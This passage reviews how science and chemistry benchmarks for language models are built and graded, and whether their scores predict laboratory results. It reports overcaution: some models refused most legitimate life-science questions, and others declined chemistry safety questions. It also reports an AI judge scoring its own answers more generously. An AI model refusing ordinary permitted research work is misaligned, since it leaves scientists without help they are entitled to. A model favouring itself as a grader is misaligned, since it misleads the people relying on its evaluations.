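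Because published protocols may be in a model's training data, OpenAI had scientists with PhDs write down protocols they had personally used for TroubleshootingBench. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps substantially. They planted three errors, such as a poor method of breaking up tissue, in each of the 52 protocols and described the failure each error would cause. Other experts reviewed the resulting 156 questions.

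Deliberately adding an error to a protocol gives a question a more certain answer than most forum threads provide. DHC never reported whether adding DTT fixed the digestion, whereas in TroubleshootingBench the question writer knows what is wrong because they introduced the error. However, the writer apparently predicted the resulting failure from experience without running the altered protocol, and another mistake might produce the same failure.

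This may partly explain why experts did badly. OpenAI tested 12 experts who had not written the questions, and the one at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, an expert at the same percentile scored 63%. The two tests use different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of offering answer options. But it suggests that identifying the one thing that went wrong in someone else's procedure is hard even for people who do such work.

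### Edits to protocols

Scientists also leave a record of their judgment when they change a protocol. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built 149 tasks from the differences between published protocols and the versions that scientists had adapted for their own work. The records came from Benchling, whose software many laboratories use to plan and document experiments. Each task has a question in a scientist's voice, the published protocol, and a rubric based on what the scientist changed and what that change affects later in the experiment. At least two reviewers with PhDs and three years of experience checked each task.

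A model's answer gets 0, 1 or 2 on each point in the rubric, and each point has a weight. If point *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and the answer gets *s*ᵢ on it, the score is

Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / (2Σ*w*ᵢ).

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a scientist wants to adapt a general digestion protocol to lentiCRISPRv2 and asks what has to change. The rubric might have three points:

| Point | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
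|---|---|---|---|
| Add fresh DTT | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Run a control without the enzyme | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Record which version of the protocol was used | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Score | | 65% | 50% |

Answer A would probably work. Answer B covers everything carefully except the chemical the enzyme needs, so the digestion would fail, but it still earns half the credit. An average score on such rubrics therefore doesn't measure how many of the answers a laboratory could have used.

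Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, the highest of nine models, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. When Sivakumar and colleagues counted only the best of ten attempts at each task, Claude's score rose to 75.3%, but a scientist would have to recognize the best attempt to benefit. The scores also depend on whether a model produced a usable answer. The open model GLM 5.2 got zero for the 12% of its attempts that were in the wrong format. If every model's attempts without a usable answer had scored like its other attempts, GLM 5.2 would have moved from eighth place to fifth.

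Sivakumar and colleagues examined the failures informally and concluded that models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental results than at tasks that need tacit knowledge, or a sense of which approach an expert would consider most likely or best. Models may lack something that comes from bench work. But competent people are also most likely to disagree on these tasks, so a specialist from another laboratory might lose the same points. Sivakumar and colleagues tested no human experts, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

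An edit to a protocol is in one respect better evidence of expert judgment than a forum reply, because the person making it usually intends to follow the protocol and will lose time and materials if the change is a bad one, while someone replying on a forum risks very little. But edits, unlike most replies, may come without a reason. If a scientist halved a volume, the rubric's writer has to work out whether the smaller volume gives better results or the reagent was running out. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that available reagents, access to instruments and earlier results constrain real changes. An edit may therefore record the best choice in one laboratory, much as "Use GFP selection if available" did in item 109.

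Neither kind of record shows that the advice worked. Benchling's records could provide better evidence than a forum archive, because scientists often repeat a procedure. An edit that a scientist kept through ten later experiments would be much stronger evidence than one they made once.

### Research tasks with expert rubrics

OpenAI's LifeSciBench covers a wider range of work, including analysing data, designing experiments and judging whether a treatment is ready for trials in people. Liu, Ho and colleagues report in *LifeSciBench* that 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience wrote the 750 tasks. The grading rubrics average about 25 points each, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the credit.

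In one published example, the model receives measurements of gene activity from spots across a slide of cervical cancer. It must sort the spots into four groups, identify the main cell type in each, and recommend the "1–2 most promising" targeted therapies, which act on proteins called antigens on the surface of tumor cells. Correct grouping earns 30 points, and recommendations and a caveat can earn another 25. Naming each of five candidate antigens earns 3 points. The example shows detailed scoring for one antigen, with 6 more points for the correct figures. If the other four also carry those 6 points, the rubric totals 100.

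On that assumption, an answer that identifies every group and recommends the two preferred drugs, with correct figures for both targets, earns 70 points and just passes. An equally accurate answer that recommends only one of the drugs, as the task allows, earns 50 and fails. A model can gain points by discussing antigens that it doesn't recommend. The rubric checks intermediate reasoning, which Genome-Bench's scoring ignores, but it also favors long answers over short ones that a busy scientist might prefer.

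The best model in the original study, GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the credit on average but passed only 36.1% of the time. On 109 tasks it earned at least half the credit while passing fewer than one attempt in five. Its pass rate was 45.1% on tasks that needed only text and 28.1% on tasks with attached files or web links. Genome-Bench's items are all text, so they can't detect this weakness.

The newest published results, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), are 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The publication doesn't specify whether these are average credit or pass rates. The improvement over GPT-Rosalind is slight if they are average credit but large if they are pass rates.

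*FrontierScience*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, helps to show how much scores depend on the task itself. GPT-5.2 scored 52 points lower on its research tasks than on its olympiad problems, though neither set offers answer options. Olympiad medallists and national coaches wrote the olympiad problems, which supply every necessary quantity and end in one number, expression or short phrase. The research tasks are parts of real research problems and should take a scientist at least three to five hours.

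That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two parts were also graded differently. A program can check most of the olympiad answers. GPT-5 graded the research tasks, and it was also one of the models tested, tying with GPT-5.2 for first place. Wang and colleagues state that GPT-5's judgments did not meaningfully differ from human ones, but they give no figures for the agreement.

### Genomic analysis with a known answer

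A problem with no answer options can still have an answer key if its data are simulated. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes 129 problems in which a model gets messy data files, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate. The model has to find faults in the data, choose a statistical method, and revise its plan if the results don't make sense. Li and Ho generated the data themselves, so they know which effects and errors are in it.

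The correct answer is the estimate that a sound analysis would recover from the files, which can differ from the number used to generate them. Li and Ho also ran plausible but mistaken analyses to confirm that these gave clearly different results, and checked that small differences in reasonable choices did not. A program can then grade the final number without a rubric or grading by a model. These problems are closer to dynamic problem-solving than Genome-Bench's items are, because the model receives the result of each step before choosing the next.

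In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, and 31.5% in a more expensive mode. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%. Models often identified a warning sign in the data but did not change the analysis to deal with it. An expert who spots a contaminated sample would normally remove it or correct for it. A multiple-choice question about contamination might not reveal this failure to revise an analysis in response to a result.

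According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. OpenAI also suggested that models might reach the maximum score by the end of the year. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 37.1%. The table with that score also lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%, an unexplained rise from its June score, so part of the increase may come from a change in the test or the settings.

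The simulated problems leave out a difficulty of real datasets, which may support two conclusions or none. Li and Ho had to exclude such cases because they needed problems with one defensible answer.

### Requests from users, and the models that grade them

K-Bench, by contrast, uses real requests and has no answer key. Brueckner and colleagues ran nine models on them and had three AI judges score the results, including any files the models produced. Two of the three judges were also among the nine models tested. Each judge gave an overall score out of 10, where 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

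The judges ranked the models almost identically. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for perfect agreement between rankings and 0 for none, was 0.955. But the judges' average scores ranged from 5.37 to 6.38, and two judges said two models reached 8, while the third said none did. K-Bench is therefore better evidence of which models are stronger than of whether any does acceptable work.

The judges' scores differed most on scientific accuracy, by 1.47 points on average, compared with 0.59 for communication. A laboratory most needs to know whether the work is accurate, and judging that takes knowledge of the field. No human scientist scored any of the work, so there is no way to tell which judge's standard is closest to a scientist's.

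Even the order of the top two models is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an average score of 8.04, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 7.62. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three judges, and the other two both ranked Claude first. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Claude 6.40, while the other judges gave Claude 8.15 and 8.29. After adjusting for GPT-5.6 Sol's general strictness, Brueckner and colleagues found that it favored its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between first and second place.

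BenchBench-Protocol has a milder version of the same problem, because GPT-5.6 Terra graded all the answers, including its own. When Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 tasks, every model scored higher than under Terra's grading, by 5.7 points on average. They reported no significant differences in scoring, but none of the nine confidence intervals in their table includes zero. Claude's own score rose the most, by 10.6 points. The ranking hardly changed, with only two pairs of neighboring models in the lower half swapping places.

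Answer matching avoids some of this, but it needs a reference answer. A rubric with specific points is a compromise, since a grader can check "adds fresh DTT" more reliably than "a scientist would accept this work". K-Bench drew its requests at random and had no specific points written for each one, so it had to use one general rubric for all of them.

### Missing baselines, private tasks and commercial interests

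Most of these tests also lack a human score and keep many of their tasks private:

| Test | Standard for a right answer | Published expert score | Tasks available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| LABBench2 | Reference answers and programs | None | Yes |
| TroubleshootingBench | The planted error | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | No |
| BenchBench-Protocol | Rubric based on an edit | None | Samples only |
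| LifeSciBench | Expert's rubric | None | Samples only |
| FrontierScience, research part | Expert's rubric | None | 60 tasks |
| GeneBench-Pro | Known result from simulated data | None | 10 of 129 |
| K-Bench | General rubric | None | No |

Experts reviewed the tasks in most of these tests. For LifeSciBench, 453 independent scientists rated the tasks, and 98.3% of their ratings agreed that the work was realistic. That is much better evidence about the questions than Genome-Bench has, but ratings don't show how well scientists would do if they attempted the tasks. To interpret a model's score of 60%, a reader needs to know whether a scientist working alone would earn 90% of the credit or 50%.

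Keeping tasks private protects them from contamination, which is a serious weakness of Genome-Bench. It also prevents outsiders from checking for bad rubrics, as they did for wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam. K-Dense has another reason to keep its tasks private, because the requests belong to its users. GeneBench-Pro has the most useful arrangement. Ten of its problems are public, the independent tester Artificial Analysis can run another 50, and OpenAI holds back the rest.

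Outside testing matters because several of the companies sell products in the field they are testing. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to approved life-science organizations. In June 2026 it released a new version of that model, followed two weeks later by LifeSciBench (OpenAI, *Introducing LifeSciBench*, 2026) and at the end of the month by GeneBench-Pro. OpenAI's models scored highest on both tests. The company says it uses LifeSciBench to guide GPT-Rosalind's development, so later scores may rise partly because it is working toward that test. Benchling and K-Dense also sell software to scientists, although another company's model scored highest on Benchling's test.

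This is a reason for caution but doesn't prove bias. Liu and colleagues disclose OpenAI's interest, and OpenAI used its own models to make GeneBench-Pro's problems harder, which would tend to lower their scores. The missing models limit the comparison more. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the results for LifeSciBench and GeneBench-Pro leave out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because those models refuse most of the questions. Both models answer GPQA Diamond, where Fable 5.1 scores 93.7%, so a laboratory that chose a model by its GPQA score could end up with one that refuses to help with its work.

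### Whether models keep the same order

Few models have results both with and without answer options, so there is little direct evidence on whether the two rankings match. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have both. On GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice, OpenAI reports 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.7% for Claude, a difference of about two questions. Claude leads by 12 points on BenchBench-Protocol, and the K-Bench judge that was not also a contestant ranked Claude first.

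One pair of models can't establish a general pattern, but scores are much closer together on GPQA than on BenchBench-Protocol. The six models in OpenAI's GPQA table are within 3.4 points of one another, or about seven questions, while the nine on BenchBench-Protocol span 25 points. Even if the true order of models were the same on the two benchmarks, GPQA could no longer show it reliably. Genome-Bench had more room at the top in 2025, but MMLU-Pro scores were also well below the maximum when Chandak and colleagues found that removing the answer options changed model rankings.

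The rankings from the two tests made from scientists' own activity, BenchBench-Protocol and K-Bench, match each other more closely. Among the six models tested on both, the order differs only by two swaps between neighbors: Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3 with GPT-5.6 Luna. In both cases the OpenAI model ranks higher on K-Bench, where the OpenAI judge gave it relatively generous scores. The agreement is encouraging because one test consists of protocol questions and the other of everything users sent, though general ability may explain some of it.

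The overall ranking may matter less than the task when choosing a model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 51.9% and 51.5% of the credit on LifeSciBench, yet Gemini alone had the highest score on 214 of the 750 tasks. On 23 of the K-Bench requests, only one model satisfied most of the judges. That model was Claude Opus 5 on 14 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol, the overall leader, on seven.

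## How chemistry test scores compare with work on practical problems

In chemistry, a program can often check whether a proposed molecule is correct, so a test can leave out answer options without needing a model or a person to grade every answer. Chemists have also answered some of the questions in the best-known multiple-choice test, using their usual tools for a portion of those.

### ChemBench

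Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, compared language models with chemists on ChemBench, a set of 2,788 questions. They compiled 1,039 by hand, from sources such as university exams, exercise sheets and question banks, and produced the other 1,749 semi-automatically, largely from chemical databases. At least two scientists besides the original contributor reviewed each question. About 91% are multiple-choice. (*ChemLLM* (2024) presents a different benchmark with the same name and 4,100 questions, so scores on the two are not comparable.)

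The human comparison used a subset of 236 questions, chosen to balance topics and skills. Kevin Jablonka, who led the project, recalls in *Behind the ChemBench Paper* that the team invited colleagues from the chemistry department, and 19 people took part. Of the 16 who described their experience, 13 were doctoral students with a master's degree and only two had progressed beyond a first postdoctoral position. Participants could not skip questions. On part of the set they could use web search and ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules, but not consult language models or other people.

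The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered almost twice as many questions correctly as the best chemist, and many other models beat the average chemist. However, the chemists had to answer questions from every branch of chemistry, whereas SecureBio's virologists answered questions only in their strongest areas.

Models did well in general and technical chemistry and poorly in analytical chemistry and safety. In one analytical task, o1-preview correctly predicted how many signals a molecule would show in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which chemists use to work out how a molecule's atoms are connected, for 22% of the questions. The chemists saw a drawing of each molecule, while the models got only its SMILES string, which represents the molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Models did no worse on complex molecules than on simple ones, which Mirza and colleagues take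 as a sign that the models relied on similarity to their training data instead of analysing the structures.

Scores on safety questions depended heavily on where the questions came from. On questions sampled from the German certification exam for selling hazardous chemicals, GPT-4 scored 71%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the chemists 3%. Guessing on single-answer questions would score higher than 3%, so many of these questions probably had several correct options, and candidates had to select all of them. The models' overall safety scores were low, however, partly because they refused some questions. Commercial models may decline to discuss substances such as cyanides.

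Mirza and colleagues also asked several leading models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. For most of them, the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4's average confidence was 4 for the six it got wrong and 1 for the only one it got right. Körner writes in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, a University of Jena article, that the chemists hesitated more and questioned their own conclusions.

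Mirza and colleagues suggest that when models outscore chemists, the result may reveal more about the limits of the questions than about the models, and that exams which worked as a proxy for people's general skill may not work for systems trained on vast amounts of text. Jablonka calls the models "superhuman" on these tests. He would try hard to recruit a student who did twice as well as the others, so perhaps laboratories should be as eager to use the models. He also argues that if models excel at the exams students take, teachers should reconsider what those exams test. The second point weakens the first, because a high exam score is a reason to recruit a student only if it predicts how the student will do in the laboratory.

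### Work that fits answer options poorly

Deducing a compound's structure from its spectra changes most when a test supplies answer options. A chemist identifying an unknown compound has to build a structure that explains every signal, and even the formula of decane, with only ten carbons and their hydrogens, has 75 possible structures. A solver given four options can predict a spectrum for each and eliminate those that don't match.

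Synthesis planning is hard to test with multiple-choice questions because most target molecules can be made in several ways, and the best route depends on the scale, the equipment and the reagents on hand. A test writer who wants one correct option must make the other routes clearly unworkable, so the question no longer tests the judgment needed to choose among workable routes. Measured results from syntheses that models have planned are better evidence of that judgment.

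The hard part of identifying a side product is thinking of it. A chemist who finds an unexpected substance in a flask has to work out what else could have formed. A multiple-choice question that names the substance as an option removes that step.

Safety questions contain a similar hint, because the solver knows from the question that there is a hazard to find. The right answer also depends on circumstances that a short question leaves out. For example, a reaction that slightly warms a small flask can run out of control in a large vessel, because the heat it produces grows with the volume while cooling depends on the surface area.

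### One exam problem in two formats

*ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) contains 4,100 multiple-choice and numerical chemistry questions at four levels of difficulty. The easiest come from online quizzes, the middle two levels from Indian school textbooks, and the hardest from JEE Main, an entrance exam for engineering colleges. On the multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 97%, 99%, 85% and 76% from the easiest level to the hardest. The top 100 students typically score 97–100% on the chemistry sections of the original exams, but they are a very select group and never took ChemPro. The main models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

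One of the questions that a model got wrong is about 2-iodo-3,3-dimethylbutane. This molecule is a chain of four carbons with iodine on carbon 2 and two extra methyl groups on carbon 3. The question gives the reagent as "t-BuOH, heat (bulky base)" and asks for the major product:

- a. 3,3-dimethyl-1-butene, in which both methyl groups stay on carbon 3 and a double bond joins carbons 1 and 2
- b. 3,3-dimethyl-2-butene, in which both stay on carbon 3 but the double bond joins carbons 2 and 3
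- c. 2,3-dimethyl-2-butene, in which one methyl group has moved to carbon 2 and the double bond joins carbons 2 and 3
- d. 2,3-dimethyl-1-butene, in which one has moved in the same way but the double bond joins carbons 1 and 2

This question takes little work in multiple-choice form. The model chose option b, which is impossible because it would give carbon 3 five bonds, and carbon forms only four. The words "bulky base" suggest that the reagent removes a hydrogen next to the iodine. Carbon 3 has no hydrogens, so the hydrogen must come from carbon 1, which makes option a the correct answer.

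As a free-response question, it might read: "You heat 2-iodo-3,3-dimethylbutane in t-BuOH. What do you expect to form, and why?" The solver now has to decide whether t-BuOH, an alcohol, will act as a base. It is a weak base, so the iodine would probably leave first, slowly, creating a positive charge on carbon 2. A methyl group would then move from carbon 3 to carbon 2, because the charge is more stable on carbon 3. The rearranged molecule would lose a hydrogen to give mainly option c, with some of option d.

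Option a would be right if the flask also contained potassium tert-butoxide, a strong base made from the same alcohol. Baranwal and Vyas converted drawn questions into text and may have lost the butoxide in the process. The question as written lacks it, so the likely main product and side product are the options the exam marks wrong. Removing the options would not correct the answer key, but a chemist could see from the model's explanation why its answer differed from the key. A rubric could give credit for identifying the weak base, the methyl shift and the effect of adding butoxide.

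Two more of the four model failures that Baranwal and Vyas print have faults in the keyed answer or the worked solution. One question asks for the moles of electrons in two moles of fluoride ions, and the keyed answer is 2.0. Each fluoride ion has ten electrons, so the answer should be 20. Another asks for the total number of atoms in three chromium compounds. The keyed total, 18, is correct, but the worked solution counts one atom too many in the first compound and one too few in the third, so the mistakes cancel out.

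### Making the model write the structure

Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, built ChemIQ from 816 short-answer questions about organic molecules. Reasoning models got 50–57% right at their highest settings, while models without long reasoning got 3–7%. The difference is much smaller on ChemBench, where the preprint cites scores of 64% for o1, a reasoning model, and 61% for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model.

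The answer format is only part of the reason, because nearly every ChemIQ question also depends on reading or writing SMILES strings. GPT-4o counted the carbon atoms in one correctly only 4% of the time. Runcie and colleagues did not test chemists, because some of the tasks are trivial for them and others are not part of their routine work.

*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tries to locate that kind of weakness with 203 free-response questions, mainly in organic chemistry, grouped into 50 bundles. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro earned the most credit, 27.8%, followed by GPT-5 with 21.5%. Human experts earned 36.3%, but Hu and colleagues don't report how many they tested or under what conditions. Elsewhere they define "domain experts" as chemistry majors at leading universities, so the comparison may be with students.

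In 23 of the bundles, the questions build on one another, and a second score rewards models for finishing the whole chain. If a model earns *S* points on a bundle and completes a fraction *ω* of it, its depth score is

2*S* sin³(π*ω*/2).

On a six-point bundle, a model that gets halfway earns 3 ordinary points and a depth score of about 2.1, while one that finishes earns 6 points and a depth score of 12. Gemini 3 Pro's total depth score was 10.7% of the stated maximum, so it rarely finished a bundle.

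A further 50 single-step questions test basic skills separately. Reasoning models were about 90% accurate on questions about the properties of compounds. The ten models scored only 29–57% on turning a compound's common name into SMILES, a task on which a chemist with ordinary software would make almost no mistakes. This weakness helps to explain why, in the main set, GPT-5 earned 36.0% of the credit for predicting which of several possible products would form but only 7.8% for writing the structures of products.

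Hu and colleagues conclude that SMILES is the main bottleneck, and point out that scores on SMILES questions account for about 82% of the variation in total scores. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because questions that involve writing structures carry about two-thirds of the points. The diagnostic questions are better evidence. Software should also help if notation is the problem, and on ChemIQ, access to a code interpreter raised o4-mini's score from 51.7% to 65.7%.

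Free-response questions had grading problems too. Hu and colleagues instructed the grading model to give no credit to answers that introduced ideas missing from both the question and the reference, "even if they are chemically true". A chemist who mentioned a side product that really forms could therefore get no credit. One of the two published bundles also contains an error. Its second part is supposed to use a different starting material from the first, but it shows the same molecule, which has a three-membered ring. The product in the answer key has a four-membered ring and one more carbon than the starting materials can supply.

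### Finding where a long solution fails

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ChemArgus*, used competition material, textbooks and research papers to write problems with several linked parts, which they graded point by point. Each model attempted the problems in three ways. It answered everything at once, took the parts in order with its own earlier answers in view, or received the correct result of the previous part before each new one. These are the shares of credit for four of the nine models when they read text descriptions in place of images:

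| Model | Everything at once | In order, own answers | With the correct previous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.5% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.4% | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 35.6% | 36.5% |

Gemini scored 12.5 points higher when it took the parts one at a time, but gained less than one more point when its previous answer was corrected. Its earlier mistakes therefore lowered its score much less than handling the whole problem at once did. Guo and colleagues say that, for models in general, handling the whole problem at once lowered scores more than any other factor they measured. But every model in the table missed at least 38% of the credit even with the correct previous result, so most of the lost credit came from the individual steps.

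ChemArgus has no expert baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, graded the answers that a program couldn't check, although its low scores give no sign that it favored itself. Scores also seem to depend a lot on the setup. With access to a separate image-reading model, GLM-5.2 rose from 23.5% to 52.0% on whole problems, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 61.5% to 46.2%. Claude also ran in different software from the others, which makes its lead harder to interpret.

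### Performance by type of work

These results come from models released at different times, so the table shows which tasks have been hard but not what the best current model can do.

| Type of work | Test and model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a compound's properties | ChemInsight, reasoning models | About 90% |
| Answering entrance-exam questions | ChemPro, o1 | 76% |
| Deducing small structures from NMR data | ChemIQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% |
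| Deducing larger structures from NMR data | ChemIQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 50 |
| Predicting products of common reactions | ChemIQ, o3-mini | 56% |
| Predicting which product forms | ChemInsight, GPT-5 | 36% of credit |
| Solving long, linked problems | ChemArgus, Claude Opus 5 | 61.5% of credit |
| Choosing between drug candidates | ChemBench, several models | Often near chance |

Recall and practical scores diverge most when a model has to produce a structure, but they also diverge among strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 nearly tie on GPQA Diamond, but Claude earned about twice as much credit on whole problems in the text version of ChemArgus. Some of that gap may come from the different software.

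The two kinds of score match more closely on which areas are hard. On ChemPro's hardest level, models did best in biochemistry and worst in organic chemistry, on both multiple-choice questions and numerical questions without answer options. Scores were low on ChemInsight, which mainly covers organic chemistry.

Language models have improved quickly at deducing structures from spectra. ChemIQ used simulated spectra, while Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on compounds from recent chemistry preprints. The model found the right structure for the more complicated compounds on most or all attempts once it was also given the starting material. This extra information makes the task easier but also more realistic, because a chemist checking the product of a reaction would normally know the starting material. In a later trial reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated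 in Lab Tests*, Claude Opus 5 interpreted two sets of data from a contract laboratory's raw instrument files in 23 and 19 minutes.

AnotherWrapper's *Organic Chemistry* (2026) lists a score of 69.2% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on a newer set of organic chemistry problems about spectra, synthesis and images of structures. It lists no other model's score.

### Tests made from chemists' own discussions

No one seems to have published a chemistry benchmark made from practitioners' discussions, as Genome-Bench was. Guo and colleagues compare ChemArgus with 14 earlier chemistry and science benchmarks, and none of the 14 appears to come from a forum. Chemistry test makers usually use sources like those for SUPERChem, one of the 14. Nearly 100 staff and students at Peking University and elsewhere took its 500 problems from unpublished exams and adapted research papers.

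The nearest equivalent is a set of 1,000 ChemBench questions based on chemists' choices. In an earlier study, 35 medicinal chemists at a drug company quickly picked which molecule in each pair they would rather pursue. The chemists agreed with one another reasonably well, but models often did no better than chance at matching their choices, even models that excelled elsewhere in ChemBench. The data doesn't include the chemists' reasons, so a model can't learn from it why a chemist rejected a molecule. A forum thread about the same pair might have recorded that one molecule was unstable or hard to make.

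## Whether scores predict results in the laboratory

A medicinal chemist's preference for one molecule over another is an opinion until someone makes and tests both. Many of the answer keys in these benchmarks are also opinions, though often very good ones. If the scores have predictive validity, models with higher scores should get better results in real work. "Results" could mean that the model does research well alone, that it helps a person do research, or that the experiments it proposes succeed. A model can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a correct cloning plan is little use to a novice who keeps contaminating the cells, while an experienced scientist may get a good idea from a plan that is half wrong.

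### Research by the model alone

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested models on questions and then on research projects that need related skills. Specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics divided their fields' projects into 43 recurring scenarios, such as deducing a structure from NMR data, and collected 1,125 multiple-choice and short-answer questions on them. Forty of the questions are about designing gene-editing experiments and choosing how to deliver CRISPR. Two of Genome-Bench's makers, Yuanhao Qu and Le Cong, took part in the study.

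The team also set up eight projects. In each one, a model proposes candidates, such as molecules or genes to disrupt, a program evaluates them, and the model uses the results to propose better ones.

GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, but the best scores by any model on the discovery questions were 75% in materials science, 71% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics. Song and colleagues conclude that general science tests are insufficient proxies for discovery. The gap is weak evidence for this conclusion because the new questions may simply be harder. If every model lost the same number of points, the models would rank in the same order on GPQA and the discovery questions.

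Models' scores on the questions often agreed with their results on the projects. Models that did well on questions about molecular properties were also good at improving molecules, and poor scores in quantum information and condensed matter physics went with poor results on a related physics problem.

Two projects did not fit the pattern. No model did well on questions about transition-metal complexes, in which other molecules surround a metal atom, yet three of the four models tested found the best of 1.37 million candidate complexes within 100 suggestions. Feedback from each round evidently made up for gaps in their knowledge of chemistry. In synthesis planning, the models scored high on the questions but often proposed invalid molecules or reactions when they had to write a whole route. They did no better than traditional planning software, and GPT-4o, an older model, produced the best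 routes.

The question format may explain part of the failure in synthesis planning. In some of those questions, the model had to pick a sensible step from a list whose other options came from unrelated reactions. When writing a route, the model has to come up with each step itself, and a single invalid step makes the whole route fail.

These projects are closer to research than the questions are, but computer programs rather than laboratory experiments evaluated the candidates. A search that takes 100 suggestions is quick on a computer, but a chemist might need days to make each compound.

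*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models on 20 decisions that laboratories had faced in drug discovery and genomics. (The benchmark is from their company, Gamow Labs, and is separate from FutureHouse's similarly named LAB-Bench.) In each case, the model received the records that existed at the time and had to choose the next experiment. *LabBench* graded the choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's own decision. GPT-6 Astra, which scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, met 40.8% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

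The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The options in a multiple-choice question can provide the same kind of hint, so a model could score high on Genome-Bench and still be poor at choosing the next experiment.

The 40% figure should be read with some caution. Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that a model had passed easily, which lowers scores. The laboratory's decision also may not have been the best available. With only 20 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's score runs from 34% to 48%.

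### Why a flawed test can still rank models

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, as Desai and colleagues found with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern within their own test, where the chemistry and physics scenarios that were hard for one leading model were usually hard for the others, with correlations above 0.8. When models differ mainly in their overall level, almost any reasonable set of questions will rank them in about the same order.

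Benchmark scores can correlate with success in the laboratory even if the benchmark doesn't measure laboratory reasoning. Suppose that general ability has a correlation of 0.9 with the scores and 0.7 with laboratory success, and that the scores and laboratory success have nothing else in common. The correlation between them will then be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Wrong answer keys need not weaken this correlation if they lower the models' scores without changing the models' order, as happened on Humanity's Last Exam.

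The prediction gets much weaker among models of similar ability. If *r* is the correlation across all models, and a smaller group's scores are only *u* times as spread out, the correlation within that group is

*r*′ = *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If the standard deviation of scores shrinks to a quarter of its original value (*u* = 0.25), a correlation of *r* = 0.63 falls to about 0.20. A benchmark could therefore reliably separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one but be nearly useless to a laboratory choosing between this year's two best models.

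Real correlations may be lower than 0.63. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of published experiments and compared the models' accuracy with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam. They found a correlation of 0.46, which they call "strong" in one place and "moderate" in another. With only 15 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.79, so the data are consistent with either a close relationship or none.

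### A trial with novices

A model that would do well by itself may still be a poor assistant, because the person using it has to ask the right questions and carry out the advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of such assistance so far. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short.

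They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory toward five goals:

- measuring small volumes accurately;
- keeping human cells alive;
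- assembling plasmids;
- producing a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy;
- measuring RNA.

They received the goals but no instructions for reaching them. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks. The table gives the success rates and the ratio between them, where a value above 1 favors the group with models. (The two cell-culture intervals are calculations from the published counts.)

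| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (about 0.97–1.60) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (about 1.02–1.60) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

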